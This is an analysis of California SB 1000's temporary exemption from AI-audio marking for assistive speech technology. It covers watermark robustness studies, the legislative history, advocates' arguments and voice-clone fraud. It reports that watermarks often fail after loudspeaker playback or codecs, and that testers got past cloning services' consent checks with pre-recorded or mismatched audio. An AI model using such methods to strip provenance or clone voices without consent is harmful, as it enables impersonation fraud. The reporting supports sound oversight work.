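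The act poses little risk to Spoken itself. Spoken may not be a covered provider, because it is debatable whether a company that connects its app to someone else's GenAI system "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" one. If Spoken is a covered provider, the exemption applies to it, so the result is the same until 2029.

ElevenLabs, however, must still mark the audio that Spoken plays in an ElevenLabs voice, because its model generated that audio. The company could argue that the app and the model form a single assistive product, and that marking its output defeats the purpose of the exemption. A court that cared mainly about purpose might be sympathetic, but the text of the law weighs against this argument because it exempts systems rather than uses.

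According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade association TechNet asked for a clear exemption for business-to-business uses because it was concerned that providers would be liable for content made by their customers' customers. The enacted text does not contain one. Such an exemption might have covered a company that supplies voices to the makers of assistive products, though perhaps not ElevenLabs in the case of Spoken, where the user holds the account.

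Within a single app, the user's choice of voice therefore affects whether speech must be marked. Spoken also works with Personal Voice, as do most of the well-known communication apps, according to Spoken's *Which AAC Apps Support Apple Personal Voice?*. If Personal Voice is exempt, a sentence in that voice passes through two exempt systems and nobody has to mark it. The same sentence in an ElevenLabs voice needs a mark. Spoken calls Personal Voice free but lower in quality, so a user who wants unmarked speech may have to accept a worse voice.

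The rules on licensees fit this arrangement badly. Spoken's users connect their own ElevenLabs accounts, so the licensee may be the user who cannot speak, rather than Spoken. Read literally, the rules might require ElevenLabs to send that user the notice about obligations under the Act that every licensee must receive. A court would probably apply the rules only to businesses that modify a system or offer it to others, where they make much more sense. But if Cboard holds a licence for its users, it looks like an ordinary licensee, and ElevenLabs would have to notify it.

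The Act also leaves unclear whether live speech needs a mark at all. The duty applies to audio "content", which the Act doesn't define. Live speech from a loudspeaker is not a file, so it cannot carry metadata. But a watermark can be part of the sound itself, so a company that already has one may struggle to argue that marking live speech is not "technically feasible". An earlier version of SB 1000 included a condition about downloads, which suggests that legislators were mainly worried about recordings, but the enacted text doesn't distinguish recordings from live speech. The cautious reading is that a provider must mark speech as it generates it, since the provider cannot know whether someone is recording.

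A voice could still be traced without its watermark. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, the company's free detection tool first checks for the watermark and, if it finds none, uses a classifier to assess from the sound whether ElevenLabs' software made the clip. On unmodified files, the classifier identifies 80% of ElevenLabs clips, and 99% of the clips it attributes to ElevenLabs are correctly attributed. A person with ALS who obtained an unmarked version of an ElevenLabs voice would therefore still have a good chance of being identified as a user of synthetic speech. The detector does not recognise other companies' watermarks, and ElevenLabs generally does not watermark output from other companies' models on its platform.

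Exempt speech can also be marked later. If someone puts an unmarked recording from a speech app into a general AI video editor, the editor's maker must mark the new video unless the change is minor. From 2028, new phones and recorders will by default mark what they record with the name of the device and the time. Suppose a man gives a wedding speech through an exempt app and a guest films it on such a phone. The file will be accurately marked as a recording, since the guest did film a man giving a speech, but it will carry no sign that an AI produced the voice.

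### Brain implants that produce speech

Experimental implants can now produce speech from brain signals. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) worked with one man whose ALS had made his speech almost impossible to understand. They recorded signals from 256 tiny electrodes in a part of his brain that controls the speech muscles, and trained a model to turn those signals directly into sound. He could not speak clearly enough to provide recordings for training, so the researchers asked him to try to say sentences shown on a screen, generated artificial speech for each sentence, and aligned its timing with his brain signals.

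The system produced speech almost instantly, in a voice modelled on recordings from before his illness. He could stress a word, raise his pitch to ask a question and sing short melodies. Listeners who transcribed his speech got nearly 60% of the words right, compared with about 4% when he spoke without the implant. The improvement is very large, but it was measured in only one person, and a listener who misses four words in ten will often lose the meaning.

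The decoder creates new audio that resembles the speech in its training data, so it is probably a GenAI system. Its only purpose is to help someone speak, so it should pass the design test. But it works for one trial participant, after brain surgery, so it is not "publicly accessible" in any ordinary sense. The researchers therefore probably never had duties under the Act and don't need the exemption.

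It is less clear whether an implant on general sale would be "publicly accessible". A patient would still need a diagnosis, a surgeon and probably an insurer willing to pay, but anyone with the right condition could in principle get one. Dedicated speech devices raise the same question to a lesser degree, since many people get them through a clinician. The Act does not define "publicly accessible", which could mean open to everyone or merely not private. The more natural reading is that a product on the market is publicly accessible even if buyers have to qualify for it, because otherwise a company could escape the Act by requiring its customers to meet a condition. Because of the exemption, the answer does not matter for implants or speech devices until 2029.

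## Why did disability advocates ask for it, and do their reasons hold?

Disability Rights California is the only disability organisation on record as asking for an exemption. On 9 June 2026, it wrote to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection about people who talk through AI voices because their disabilities affect their speech. It argued that marking this speech as AI-generated could misdescribe words that a person had composed and could reveal that the speaker has a disability. It suggested exempting audio-based assistive technologies, whereas the exemption in SB 1000 also covers tools that generate pictures and video. How well each of its reasons holds depends largely on where the speech goes after the device produces it.

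### The letter of 9 June

Disability Rights California is the state's agency for protecting the rights of people with disabilities. In 1975 Congress required every state and territory to have one, according to the organisation's *Protection and Advocacy (P&A)*. Its *About Us* lists litigation, investigations and public policy among its activities and calls it the largest disability rights organisation in the nation. Its mandate covers every kind of disability, so it is not specifically an association of people who use speech devices.

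The committee's staff quoted part of the letter in their analysis for the hearing on 16 June. In that passage, Disability Rights California objected that the bill did not adequately account for people who use generative AI as assistive technology, especially those with disabilities that affect verbal communication, such as ALS and cerebral palsy. It wrote that AI voice tools "function as a substitute for natural speech" when these people deal with service providers, take part in professional and public life, and talk to people they know. It argued that labelling this speech could pass off "human-authored speech as synthetic content" and could unintentionally reveal that the speaker has a disability. The rest of this section calls the first point the authorship argument and the second the privacy argument.

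The organisation's formal position was "support if amended", meaning it would back the bill if legislators changed it, so it did not object to marking AI content in general. Senator Becker feared that bad actors would exploit an outright exemption, so he initially chose a different amendment.

The bill analyses name no other disability organisation on either side. The Senate floor analysis of 25 August, which CalMatters reproduces, lists three supporters but not Disability Rights California. It also omits TechNet and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had offered conditional support too, so the list may include only groups whose support was unconditional. Disability Rights California's absence therefore probably doesn't mean that it was unhappy with the final text. The record doesn't show whether groups representing deaf or blind people, or people who use speech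 devices, agreed with the letter.

### Live conversation and phone calls

Much of the speech the letter describes is live, and a hidden mark has very little effect in live speech. Suppose a man with cerebral palsy orders lunch through a speech app. The sound from the loudspeaker has no metadata, and nobody at the counter would notice an inaudible watermark. To find one, the person serving him would have to record the order, guess which company's software made the voice, and upload the recording to that company's verification tool.

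The watermark would also have to remain readable after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone in the room. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this with nine watermarking schemes. For each scheme, they played five marked samples through a loudspeaker and recorded them again from 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres away. They then measured the share of the watermark's bits (ones and zeros) that a decoder read correctly. Before playback, the share was close to 100%. After playback, it fell to roughly 50% for seven of the nine schemes, the same as random guessing. The other two, WavMark and Timbre, still worked well at half a metre, but at the longer distances most schemes fell below 60%.

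The test used only five samples for each of the nine schemes, and it did not include SynthID, the Google DeepMind watermark that ElevenLabs has adopted, which may do better or worse. But the results suggest that a bystander recording from across a room would usually not capture a readable watermark. A friend whose phone lies on the table next to the speech device might capture one, depending on the scheme.

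Phone calls pose other problems for watermarks. *CallShield* (2026) describes a watermark built to work at 8,000 sound samples per second, in 40-millisecond slices, because earlier designs assumed higher-quality audio and didn't need to work in real time. Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Watermark*, likewise note that software typically adds and checks watermarks offline, so someone answering a call can't use them to judge the voice as they hear it.

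Ordinary processing can also destroy a watermark. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) report in *CRAW* that existing watermarks added to speech after it is generated fail under neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress and rebuild sound, and under denoisers, which remove background noise. Both are routine in the transmission and storage of audio, so a call could lose its watermark without anyone trying to remove it.

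Neither argument has much force in live conversation for now, because a mark that nobody can read can't easily misdescribe or expose a speaker. This could change as watermarking improves. Chernin and Fetaya's own scheme survives neural codecs and denoisers better than earlier schemes did, and *CallShield* shows that researchers are working on the phone network specifically. The Act requires durable marks only as far as they are technically feasible, so better methods would probably raise what it requires of providers. If banks or phone companies then began to screen calls for AI watermarks automatically, a customer who speaks through a device could have trouble getting past the first question. Nothing in the legislative record suggests that any bank or phone company plans to do this.

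### Recordings and posted videos

Recordings are different because a file can carry both kinds of mark. A voice message that someone sends as an audio file can contain both a watermark in the sound and the full disclosure in its metadata.

Metadata is more fragile than watermarks. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, explain that re-encoding a file or uploading it to a platform can remove or invalidate its provenance record. They tested watermarked versions of 46 sound clips, 40 of them speech, against ten routine changes, including MP3 and AAC compression, added noise and a drop in volume. AudioSeal, an openly available watermark developed with voice cloning in mind, had the best overall balance of quality, durability, speed and cost. The ranking included only schemes that kept at least 95% of their bits readable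 after MP3 compression at a common setting, both on average and in the worst group of clips.

These results slightly overstate how well the watermarks survive. Before decoding, the researchers lined up each compressed clip with the original, which someone who has only the compressed file cannot do. They also tested ordinary handling rather than deliberate attacks. Even so, the watermarks survive compression much better than playback through a loudspeaker, so one that would probably be lost in a café has a good chance of surviving in a voice message.

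The watermark that survives may hold very little information, though. AudioSeal carries 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values, far too few to spell out a company's name, a version and a time, or to give every file its own identifier. A watermark like this can only point to a fuller record somewhere else. The technical standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity allow software to read the watermark in a file that has lost its metadata and use it to look up the original record. A recording that lost its disclosure on the way to a listener could therefore get it back later.

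Large platforms will make these records much easier to see from 1 January 2027, when rules added by AB 853 will require them to look for provenance data and govern how they display it. If the data reliably indicates that a GenAI system generated or substantially altered the content, the platform's interface must make certain facts available "clearly and conspicuously", including the name of the system. The law does not require a caption across the picture, so a platform might use a small icon that opens a panel with the details. Either way, viewers will no longer need to suspect that AI was involved, find the right tool and upload a file.

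Suppose a teacher with ALS records a talk using Harbour Voice Bank, a speech app for people with ALS made by Harbour Audio, the imagined company from earlier sections, and posts the video. If the app had to put a hidden mark in its audio in a standard format, a platform covered by the rules would show a visible label telling her viewers that Harbour Voice Bank generated or altered the content. Because the app is exempt until 2029, Harbour Audio can leave the audio unmarked, and the platform then has nothing to show. If she had used a general voice service instead, the service would have to mark the audio, and the label could appear from next month.

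Platforms have to detect provenance data that is "embedded into or attached to" content in a format that follows the standards. Metadata in a standard format plainly counts, but it is unclear whether a watermark that only points to a record stored elsewhere does. The statute doesn't require platforms to follow the pointer.

| Where the speech goes | Does metadata travel with it? | Does a watermark in the sound survive? | Who is likely to notice? |
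|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation in a room | No | Usually not, except perhaps at close range | Someone who records it and checks the recording with the right tool |
| Phone call | No | Uncertain, and worse with heavy processing | Almost nobody during the call |
| Voice message as a file | Yes, unless software removes it | Usually, after ordinary compression | Someone who decides to check the file |
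| Video on a large platform from 2027 | Yes, if it survives until the upload | Usually, after ordinary compression | Anyone who sees the platform's notice |

The platform rules cover messaging services only if users can send content to more than 100 people at once, and they exclude telecommunications services, so a voicemail will not be labelled. The speech most likely to be labelled is therefore what the letter calls "public discourse", such as recorded talks, campaign videos, podcasts and posts.

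### Is it wrong to call this speech synthetic?

The mark would be literally accurate, because software did produce the teacher's voice. The Act requires providers to disclose whether their system created or altered image, video or audio content, and a speech app creates audio. The required information doesn't include who composed the words.

The authorship argument is about what viewers conclude from the mark. Because the Act's marking duty does not cover text, the mark doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the words being spoken. A recording of a politician reading a speech written entirely by a chatbot needs no mark, but a recording does need one if a woman with cerebral palsy spends a week writing a speech and has a general voice service read it aloud. Anyone who uses the mark to judge whose ideas they are hearing will be wrong in both cases.

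There is some reason to expect this mistake, because people involved in making the law came close to making it. The committee used "fake" as shorthand for AI-generated content. In his statement supporting SB 1000, Becker warned that visible labels imply that "labeled content is suspect", whether or not it is. He gave this as one reason to drop the option of a visible label, but it applies equally to the notices that platforms must show from January, which SB 1000 left in place. His warning is probably the best support for the authorship argument in the legislative record, though he was not writing about disability.

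Security researchers make a similar assumption for understandable reasons. Hao and colleagues built a scheme to protect people from callers who impersonate someone they trust. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, picks up the reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks, and embeds them in the speech as a watermark. The other phone accepts the caller only if the sound and the movements match. In a test with 22 speakers, the scheme added less than a fifth of a second of delay. A caller who types her words and lets a device say them would have no matching movements, so the scheme would presumably reject her as an impostor. It is a prototype that both callers must choose to install, and it is unrelated to the Act. But it shows how a system can treat a synthetic voice as a false identity without anyone intending to exclude disabled people.

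Evidence on how ordinary listeners react is more indirect. In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020) played 95 adults voice clips of IBM's Watson, a humanoid robot called Sophia, and real people, with five clips of each kind. The participants rated the voices on qualities such as trustworthiness, naturalness and likability, and the speakers on credibility and eeriness. The more human a synthetic voice sounded to them, the less eerie and more likable they found it.

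This suggests that sounding human matters socially, which helps explain why people value a good voice clone. It doesn't show that a label would cancel the benefit. The study compared different voices rather than the same voice with and without a label, and none of the synthetic voices belonged to a disabled person who was using it to talk. The voices are also six years old, and synthetic speech has improved greatly since.

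The prediction that a mark would make people think less of a speaker's words is plausible, but neither the committee's analysis nor the passage it quotes from the letter cites a direct test of it. Such a test would play the same recording to two groups, tell only one that AI produced the voice, and compare how much each group trusts the speaker. It would also tell some listeners that the speaker cannot talk without a device, since knowing this might remove the suspicion.

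An obvious objection to the authorship argument is that it applies to far more than assistive technology. The museum employee who typed a paragraph into Harbour Audio's narration app also wrote every word herself. If human authorship were enough to make a mark misleading, almost every text-to-speech product would deserve an exemption, and the Act would cover much less synthetic audio.

Disability Rights California's argument about a "substitute for natural speech" works better as a complaint about unequal treatment than as one about mischaracterisation. The museum employee can read the paragraph aloud if she doesn't want the mark. A person who has lost her speech can't, so everything she records in a voice from a marked system would carry the mark, including a birthday greeting. The burden on her is much heavier, though the mark is just as accurate.

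"Human-authored" is also less clear-cut than it appears in the letter. A speech app might turn the words "tired" and "home" into a polite request to leave, or let the user choose from three complete replies. The person still decides what to say, but the software has written part of it. Such features would matter a great deal to someone who types slowly with their eyes, and the exemption applies even when the user didn't compose the output word for word.

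Listeners have interests too. Hao and colleagues point out that people often do little better than chance at telling cloned voices from real ones, and criminals use clones to impersonate relatives and employers. A bank clerk who has never met the caller has a fair reason to want to know that software produced the voice.

The mark is much less useful, however, to people who know the speaker. Suppose a mother receives a voice message in which her son, who has ALS, asks for money. A mark under the Act would be evidence that the audio was generated, but her son's genuine messages also come from a voice clone, so she could not tell from the mark whether he or a thief typed the words.

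A digital signature could help her, and it addresses the authorship problem more directly than removing the mark does. The Act defines a digital signature as a cryptographic method that identifies who attests to the information in a signed section of a file. Platforms will have to show whether any signature is available. If her son's app signed his messages in his name, a stranger with a copy of his voice could not easily produce the same signature. However, the Act doesn't require speech apps to offer signatures, and a speaker who signs a message gives up some privacy.

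### Would a mark reveal a disability?

The privacy argument applies even when the label is accurate. If a label reveals that someone cannot speak, the harm is that it discloses a true fact the person did not choose to share.

A mark names the provider and its system, and how much it reveals about the speaker depends on those names. "Harbour Voice Bank" on a video all but reveals that the speaker has lost, or expects to lose, the ability to talk. The name of a general voice service reveals much less, since companies, YouTubers and museums use such services too. A viewer may wonder why someone would use an AI voice to thank friends for a get-well card, but there are explanations other than a speech disability.

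The privacy argument is therefore strongest for purpose-built tools, which the exemption covers, and weaker for general services, which it leaves out. In this respect the exemption fits the letter quite well. The authorship argument applies to both, because a label that makes speech look machine-made does so whichever software produced it. A person with ALS who speaks through an ElevenLabs voice clone keeps most of the privacy that the advocates wanted to protect, but the exemption doesn't stop a label from making their speech look machine-made.

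The effect of a mark also depends on what the audience already knows. In a room, people can often see the device and may notice the rhythm of the conversation. *A qualitative evidence synthesis of the experiences and perspectives of communicating* quotes a study participant who described their speech-generating device as slow and said that it made conversations slow. A mark would add nothing in that setting. In an edited recording the pauses are gone, and if the voice is a good clone, the mark may be the only sign that the speaker did not talk in the usual way. As synthetic voices improve, people who use them can increasingly choose whether to mention that they do, and a visible label takes away more of that choice.

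People who use communication aids vary widely in how they feel about them. Some participants in the studies the synthesis covers "felt silly" because they saw these ways of communicating as abnormal. One compared giving up their own voice to "admitting defeat". Others accepted their devices as a necessary compromise, and one called communication aids "essential". These differences suggest that some people would mind a public notice about their voice a good deal and others hardly at all, which is an argument for letting each speaker decide. They don't show how listeners would respond to a label, because the studies report users' feelings about their own speech.

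The Act's privacy rules may not help. The only data platforms must display is "system provenance data", which by definition cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. A lawyer for the teacher with ALS could argue that "Harbour Voice Bank" is associated with her as soon as it appears beside her name and face, so the platform need not show it. The argument is reasonable but probably fails. The same definition expressly includes the type of system that produced the content, which suggests that legislators were thinking about what the data contains, not the page where it appears. If the page counted, any video of an identifiable person could fall outside the display rules.

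The two arguments also conflict over remedies. The simplest remedy for mischaracterisation is a fuller label, such as "spoken through a communication device, words by the user", but that would also reveal the disability. The Act's own solution for 2029, marking the system as assistive, has the same drawback. An exemption avoids both problems by leaving the label out, so it is easy to see why Disability Rights California suggested one.

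A neutral label, such as "AI voice, human text", might work better. It would be true of both the teacher's talk and the museum's audio guide, so it would not single out disabled people. The Act allows providers to add this to the required information, but they usually can't check whether a person wrote the text, because a user could paste in a chatbot's essay. Fraudsters would also welcome the label on scripts they wrote themselves, where it would be accurate.

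Both arguments are about a person's own speech. They don't explain why the exemption should cover automated audio description, where software describes a film, or an app that generates picture symbols for a classroom. A label on those products would not misattribute anyone's words, and it would seldom reveal anything about a particular person. Usually, only the user hears a screen reader's voice. A good case for exempting these tools would have to rest on something else, such as the cost of compliance for small companies, and Disability Rights California did not make that case in the passage the committee quoted.

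## How did the bill arrive at a temporary exemption, and what part did industry play?

SB 1000 contained an accessibility exemption when Senator Becker introduced it on 9 February 2026, four months before Disability Rights California wrote its letter. Becker deleted that exemption in March and declined to create a full one in June. In August the Assembly added the temporary exemption that became law. The bill analyses give a reason for the June decision but not for the other changes. The analyses and the June hearing contain no request from a company or trade association for an assistive technology exemption in SB 1000. The source of the February wording is unknown.

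### The four drafts

The February bill would have permanently exempted any product, service or application that was "primarily marketed and intended to facilitate accessibility for disabled individuals" and was designed, as far as technically feasible, to prevent people from downloading, storing or otherwise appropriating its output. The summary of the introduced bill on the tracking site BillTrack50 (2026) lists this exemption alongside the removal of the one-million-user threshold, so the draft that first brought small makers under the Act also offered some of them an exemption.

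Becker treated video games similarly in the same draft, exempting only those "incapable of producing highly realistic videos or images". Both exemptions covered output that was unlikely to deceive the public because it either looked artificial or stayed inside the product.

On 26 March, before the bill's first hearing, Becker deleted the accessibility exemption and kept the one for games. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for the hearing on 13 April, lists a dozen changes to the law and does not mention accessibility. Neither does the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), which senators received in May. Both analyses compare the bill with existing law, so there was no particular reason to include a provision that had already been deleted. When the Senate passed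 the bill 33–1 on 19 May, the text contained no special treatment for disabled people's tools.

Becker amended the bill again on 9 June, when it was in the Assembly. He added the definition of assistive technology and a requirement that the latent disclosure indicate whether the system was "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". Makers of such systems would still have had to mark their output.

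The Assembly made the last changes on 21 August. It exempted assistive systems until 1 January 2029, postponed the new item to the same date, and set a $50,000 penalty per violation for falsely representing a system as assistive. The table compares what the four versions would have required of a speech app built for people with disabilities.

| Version | Is the app exempt? | What must a recorded message carry? |
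|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Only if its design prevents people from saving its output | A latent disclosure, if the app lets users save messages |
| 26 March | No | A latent disclosure |
| 9 June | No | A latent disclosure that also identifies the system as assistive |
| 21 August | Yes, until 1 January 2029 | Nothing before that date, then the same as in the June version |

### One recorded message under each draft

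Suppose the teacher with ALS from the previous section is ill and wants to send her class a message. She types it into Harbour Voice Bank, the imagined speech app, saves the speech as a sound file and emails it to a colleague.

Under the February draft, her app would not have qualified for the exemption, because it lets her save the file. The words "technically feasible" would not have changed this, because Harbour Audio can easily leave out the save button, even though it can't stop a bystander from recording a loudspeaker. To qualify, the company would have had to remove the save feature, which she needs for this message, a voicemail greeting or a recorded lecture.

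Her live speech could have gone unmarked if the company had accepted that condition, but the advocates' concerns are weakest for live conversation.

The condition suits a screen reader much better, because its user listens to the output and seldom needs a copy. Whoever wrote it may have had in mind audio that disabled people listen to, rather than speech they send to others. It may also have been a precaution against fraud, since a scammer needs to get the audio out of the app.

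Under the March draft, Harbour Audio would have had to mark the teacher's message like any other AI-generated audio, despite its small size. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an August blog post for software engineers, points out that anyone who adapted an open image model and posted the result publicly would have personally taken on all of a provider's duties. Under the same reading, a volunteer who adapted an open speech model for people with cerebral palsy and shared it online would also have had those duties.

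The June draft made compliance easier for such people by letting them rely on a third party's verification tool instead of running their own. According to the blog post, this is the most important part of the bill for small providers. But the draft would also have made the teacher's message disclose more, because the file would have identified Harbour Voice Bank as assistive technology as well as naming it. That label would add little to that name, but it would reveal much more about someone whose speech app had a neutral name.

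Under the enacted version, Harbour Audio doesn't have to put a mark in the file until 2029. If the teacher had used a general voice service instead, all four versions would have required one.

### Why Becker refused a full exemption in June

Becker was concerned that an outright exemption "could enable bad actors to avoid disclosure requirements", according to the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That clause is the only recorded reason for making the exemption temporary. There is no example in the analysis, and no indication of whether the same concern led him to delete the February exemption.

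This could happen in at least two ways. A company could present an ordinary voice generator as assistive technology, or a fraudster could use a genuine speech app to imitate someone. The June draft dealt with both by requiring every system to mark its output. A company that lied about its product would still have had to mark its audio, so it would have gained little by doing so.

The February draft offered some protection too, because a qualifying app could not readily give a fraudster an unmarked file. A prosecutor could have tested that condition by trying to save a file. The August draft relies on a penalty instead, which may deter a dishonest company but does nothing about a fraudster who clones a relative's voice with a genuine speech app, since the fraudster makes no claim about how the app was designed. The August draft does let honest users save and send unmarked speech, which the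 February draft would not have allowed.

Becker's June amendment has the same date as the letter from Disability Rights California. He had probably heard the concern earlier, because an amendment takes time to draft. The letter's complaint that the bill did not adequately account for assistive uses also fits the March text better than the June one, which at least mentioned them.

The committee's staff suggested that Becker delay the new item to give existing disclosure technologies time to adjust, but did not suggest delaying the marking duty. If legislators had only delayed the item, speech apps would have had to mark their output for more than two years without the item meant to answer the advocates' concern. The temporary exemption prevents this, which is probably why it ends on the same date as the delay.

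The August floor analyses reproduced by CalMatters do not explain why legislators accepted an exemption after Becker had resisted one, or why they chose 2029. The Assembly's analysis gives the most prominence to new rules for businesses that license AI systems. The Senate's opening summary of the Assembly amendments mentions the new item and the ban on false claims, but puts the exemption under "other changes". The bill had passed both of its Assembly committees by 21 August, so no committee held a hearing on the exemption in its final form.

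### What companies asked for in SB 1000

Both Senate analyses call the bill "author-sponsored", which means that Becker put it forward himself and not on behalf of an outside organisation. They also call it "a product of many stakeholder conversations". In CalMatters' transcript of the 16 June hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Becker tells members that he drafted the text with people from industry, civil society and international authorities. Industry clearly helped shape the bill, but these sources do not show which parts it influenced.

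The trade association TechNet left the clearest record of what it wanted. It had opposed the original Act, but it and several other organisations moved to neutral in TechNet's *SB 942 AI Transparency Act Removing Opposition* (2024), citing amendments and a later starting date. TechNet's position on SB 1000 was "support if amended". The Assembly committee quoted three of its requests, and none concerned disability or assistive technology.

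TechNet did not get the business-to-business exemption it wanted. It also objected to limits on the operational data that companies could use to maintain and improve their disclosure tools. The August amendments left those limits as they were in June.

It also complained that the bill made model developers police their customers, and argued that licensees should have to comply directly. It got part of what it wanted. The June draft required a provider that learned of a licensee's non-compliant changes to end the licensee's authorisation. The August draft lets the provider send a notice instead, which leaves the licensee to fix the problem.

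Like TechNet, the software-hosting company GitHub asked for changes to the licensing rules. Together with Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla, it objected that open source licences are designed to be irrevocable. They proposed following a European code that only requires developers to notify downstream users of good practice. The enacted text comes fairly close to this, since it now allows a notice in place of revocation.

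WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and preserve audiovisual evidence, supported the bill in a letter to Becker dated 17 August. It urged the Legislature to keep mandatory termination as drafted, arguing that a developer's compliance protects nobody once a licensee removes the marks. Four days later, the Assembly made termination optional and did not adopt WITNESS's proposal that software generate a new disclosure when a minor edit, such as cropping, breaks the old one.

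The record on video games is similar. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the original Act's exemption was meant to address the video game industry's concerns, and that Becker had dropped his plan to narrow it after negotiations with industry and the committee. At the hearing, Becker said that he had worked extensively with the entertainment industry and was confident in the existing exemptions. But the August draft narrowed the exemption to video games, without the February condition that the games be incapable of realistic output.

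For the assistive technology exemption, the same staff named Disability Rights California and no company. They had recorded industry's influence on the neighbouring exemption, so they would probably have mentioned a formal industry request for this one if they had known of it. This is only moderate evidence that industry did not ask for the exemption, because the committee quoted only part of TechNet's letter and companies can make requests in meetings that leave no public record. Some technology companies stood to benefit because they make speech and screen-reading features that could qualify, but that is not evidence that they asked for the exemption.

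At the committee hearing, a lobbyist for Google and Adobe supported SB 1000 and hoped it would become law before the original Act's duties began, to avoid confusion. No witness opposed the bill, and no member asked about it. Nobody mentioned disability or assistive technology during the discussion, although the item for assistive systems had been added only a week earlier. The committee approved the bill 15–0.

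### TechNet's request on the advertising bill

Earlier in the same hearing, TechNet did ask for an accessibility exemption, but in SB 1050, a bill about synthetic performers in advertisements. Robert Boykin, speaking for TechNet, said the bill "should exempt accessibility features", such as AI captioning, audio description and sign language overlays, which he said served disabled consumers and posed no risk of deception.

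The exemption in SB 1000 did not originate with Boykin's argument, which concerned a different AI disclosure bill that the committee heard the same afternoon. Boykin was talking about features that help disabled people follow an advertisement, while Disability Rights California was concerned with people who use AI to speak for themselves. His argument also doesn't easily apply to SB 1000, because a sign language overlay seldom deceives anyone about who is talking. A voice clone could, which is why Becker was cautious.

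The testimony shows that TechNet was thinking about accessibility that month, so it is slightly more significant that the committee quoted nothing on the subject from TechNet's SB 1000 letter. The February draft of SB 1000 also used the word "accessibility", but the word is too common to connect the draft to TechNet.

### Did other supporters object to exemptions?

No organisation is on record opposing the assistive technology exemption, but two of the bill's supporters had made arguments that count against exemptions in general. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy praised SB 1000 for making all creators of generative AI systems responsible for latent disclosures, and stressed the importance of attaching provenance information to "all AI-generated content". It also welcomed the removal of vague exceptions, such as the one for "interactive experiences". The June amendments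 had restored that phrase before the Assembly committee quoted this praise, and the August amendments removed it again.

WITNESS warned that if only some AI content carries marks, the public will learn that marks are unreliable. It was writing about licensees who remove marks, but an exempt speech app has the same effect, because listeners hear a synthetic voice and find no mark. The damage is probably small as long as the exemption covers only specialised tools, because these produce a small share of synthetic audio and much of the rest will lose its marks anyway. It would be more serious if general voice services found a way to qualify.

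These groups had little time to respond to the exemption itself. It appeared in the bill four days after WITNESS sent its letter and four days before the Assembly passed the bill. The Senate's floor analysis, which recorded no opposition, is dated the same day as the Assembly vote.

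## What stops a company from falsely claiming the exemption?

The main deterrent is a penalty of $50,000 for each day a company falsely claims the exemption, ten times the Act's ordinary penalty. No official checks a claim in advance. The penalty should deter an established company that advertises its product as assistive technology. But a company can leave its audio unmarked without saying why, and then only the ordinary penalty clearly applies.

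Suppose Harbour Audio, the imagined company from earlier sections, adds voice cloning to Harbour Narrator, its general narration app. It renames the app an "accessibility voice tool", keeps selling it to everyone and stops marking the audio. A fraudster uses the app to clone a famous investor's voice and posts a video in which the investor seems to recommend a worthless fund. Famous people are easy targets because, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, plenty of recordings of them are online. From next month, a large platform would have to tell viewers about any provenance data in the video, but there is none. Senator Becker probably had something like this in mind in June, when he worried about bad actors.

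### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

Nobody has a reliable total. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). PPC Land explains that analysts included a complaint only if the person filing it mentioned AI, so the figure leaves out victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic.

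"Distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million of those losses, while investment fraud accounted for $632 million. Some of the investment schemes used AI-generated voices and videos of celebrities and executives, but others used chatbots to write messages, so the share that involved cloned voices is unknown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reports $3.5 billion in losses from imposter scams in 2025, but that figure covers texts, emails and calls, whether or not they used AI.

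A false claim to the exemption would probably help investment fraudsters more than scammers who phone people and pretend to be someone in distress. Hidden marks do almost nothing during a phone call, so a caller gains little from an unmarked voice. A fraudster who posts a fake endorsement on a large platform may gain more, because a mark that survived the upload could lead to a visible notice.

Viewers would struggle to spot such a fake by ear. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about four out of five comparisons, and they recognised only about 60% of the AI-generated voices as artificial. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to the first 10 to 15 seconds of scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. That study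 was small and used ordinary synthetic voices, not clones. Friends and partners may be harder to fool, according to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which tested only voices its listeners didn't know.

### What cloning services check now

Many cloning services do little to check that a customer has permission to copy a voice. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box saying they had permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing a recorded voice from a computer. Descript's check was better because it required a specific spoken statement of consent.

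A company can have a real connection to disability and still sell a general voice cloning service, as Speechify does. Its founder started it to help himself and others with dyslexia and similar disabilities. It now also sells Speechify Studio, a set of voice tools for "creators and businesses", with cloning from $19 a month. In July, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) asked the FTC and state attorneys general to act against the company.

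Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint, which is based on tests of free and paid accounts. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat a fake message that voters received before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Customers are supposed to read a script aloud before Studio clones a voice, but Studio accepted a recording of different words. Studio also read out a fake tax demand and a supposed grandchild's plea for bail money. Paid subscribers can export cloned speech as ordinary sound files.

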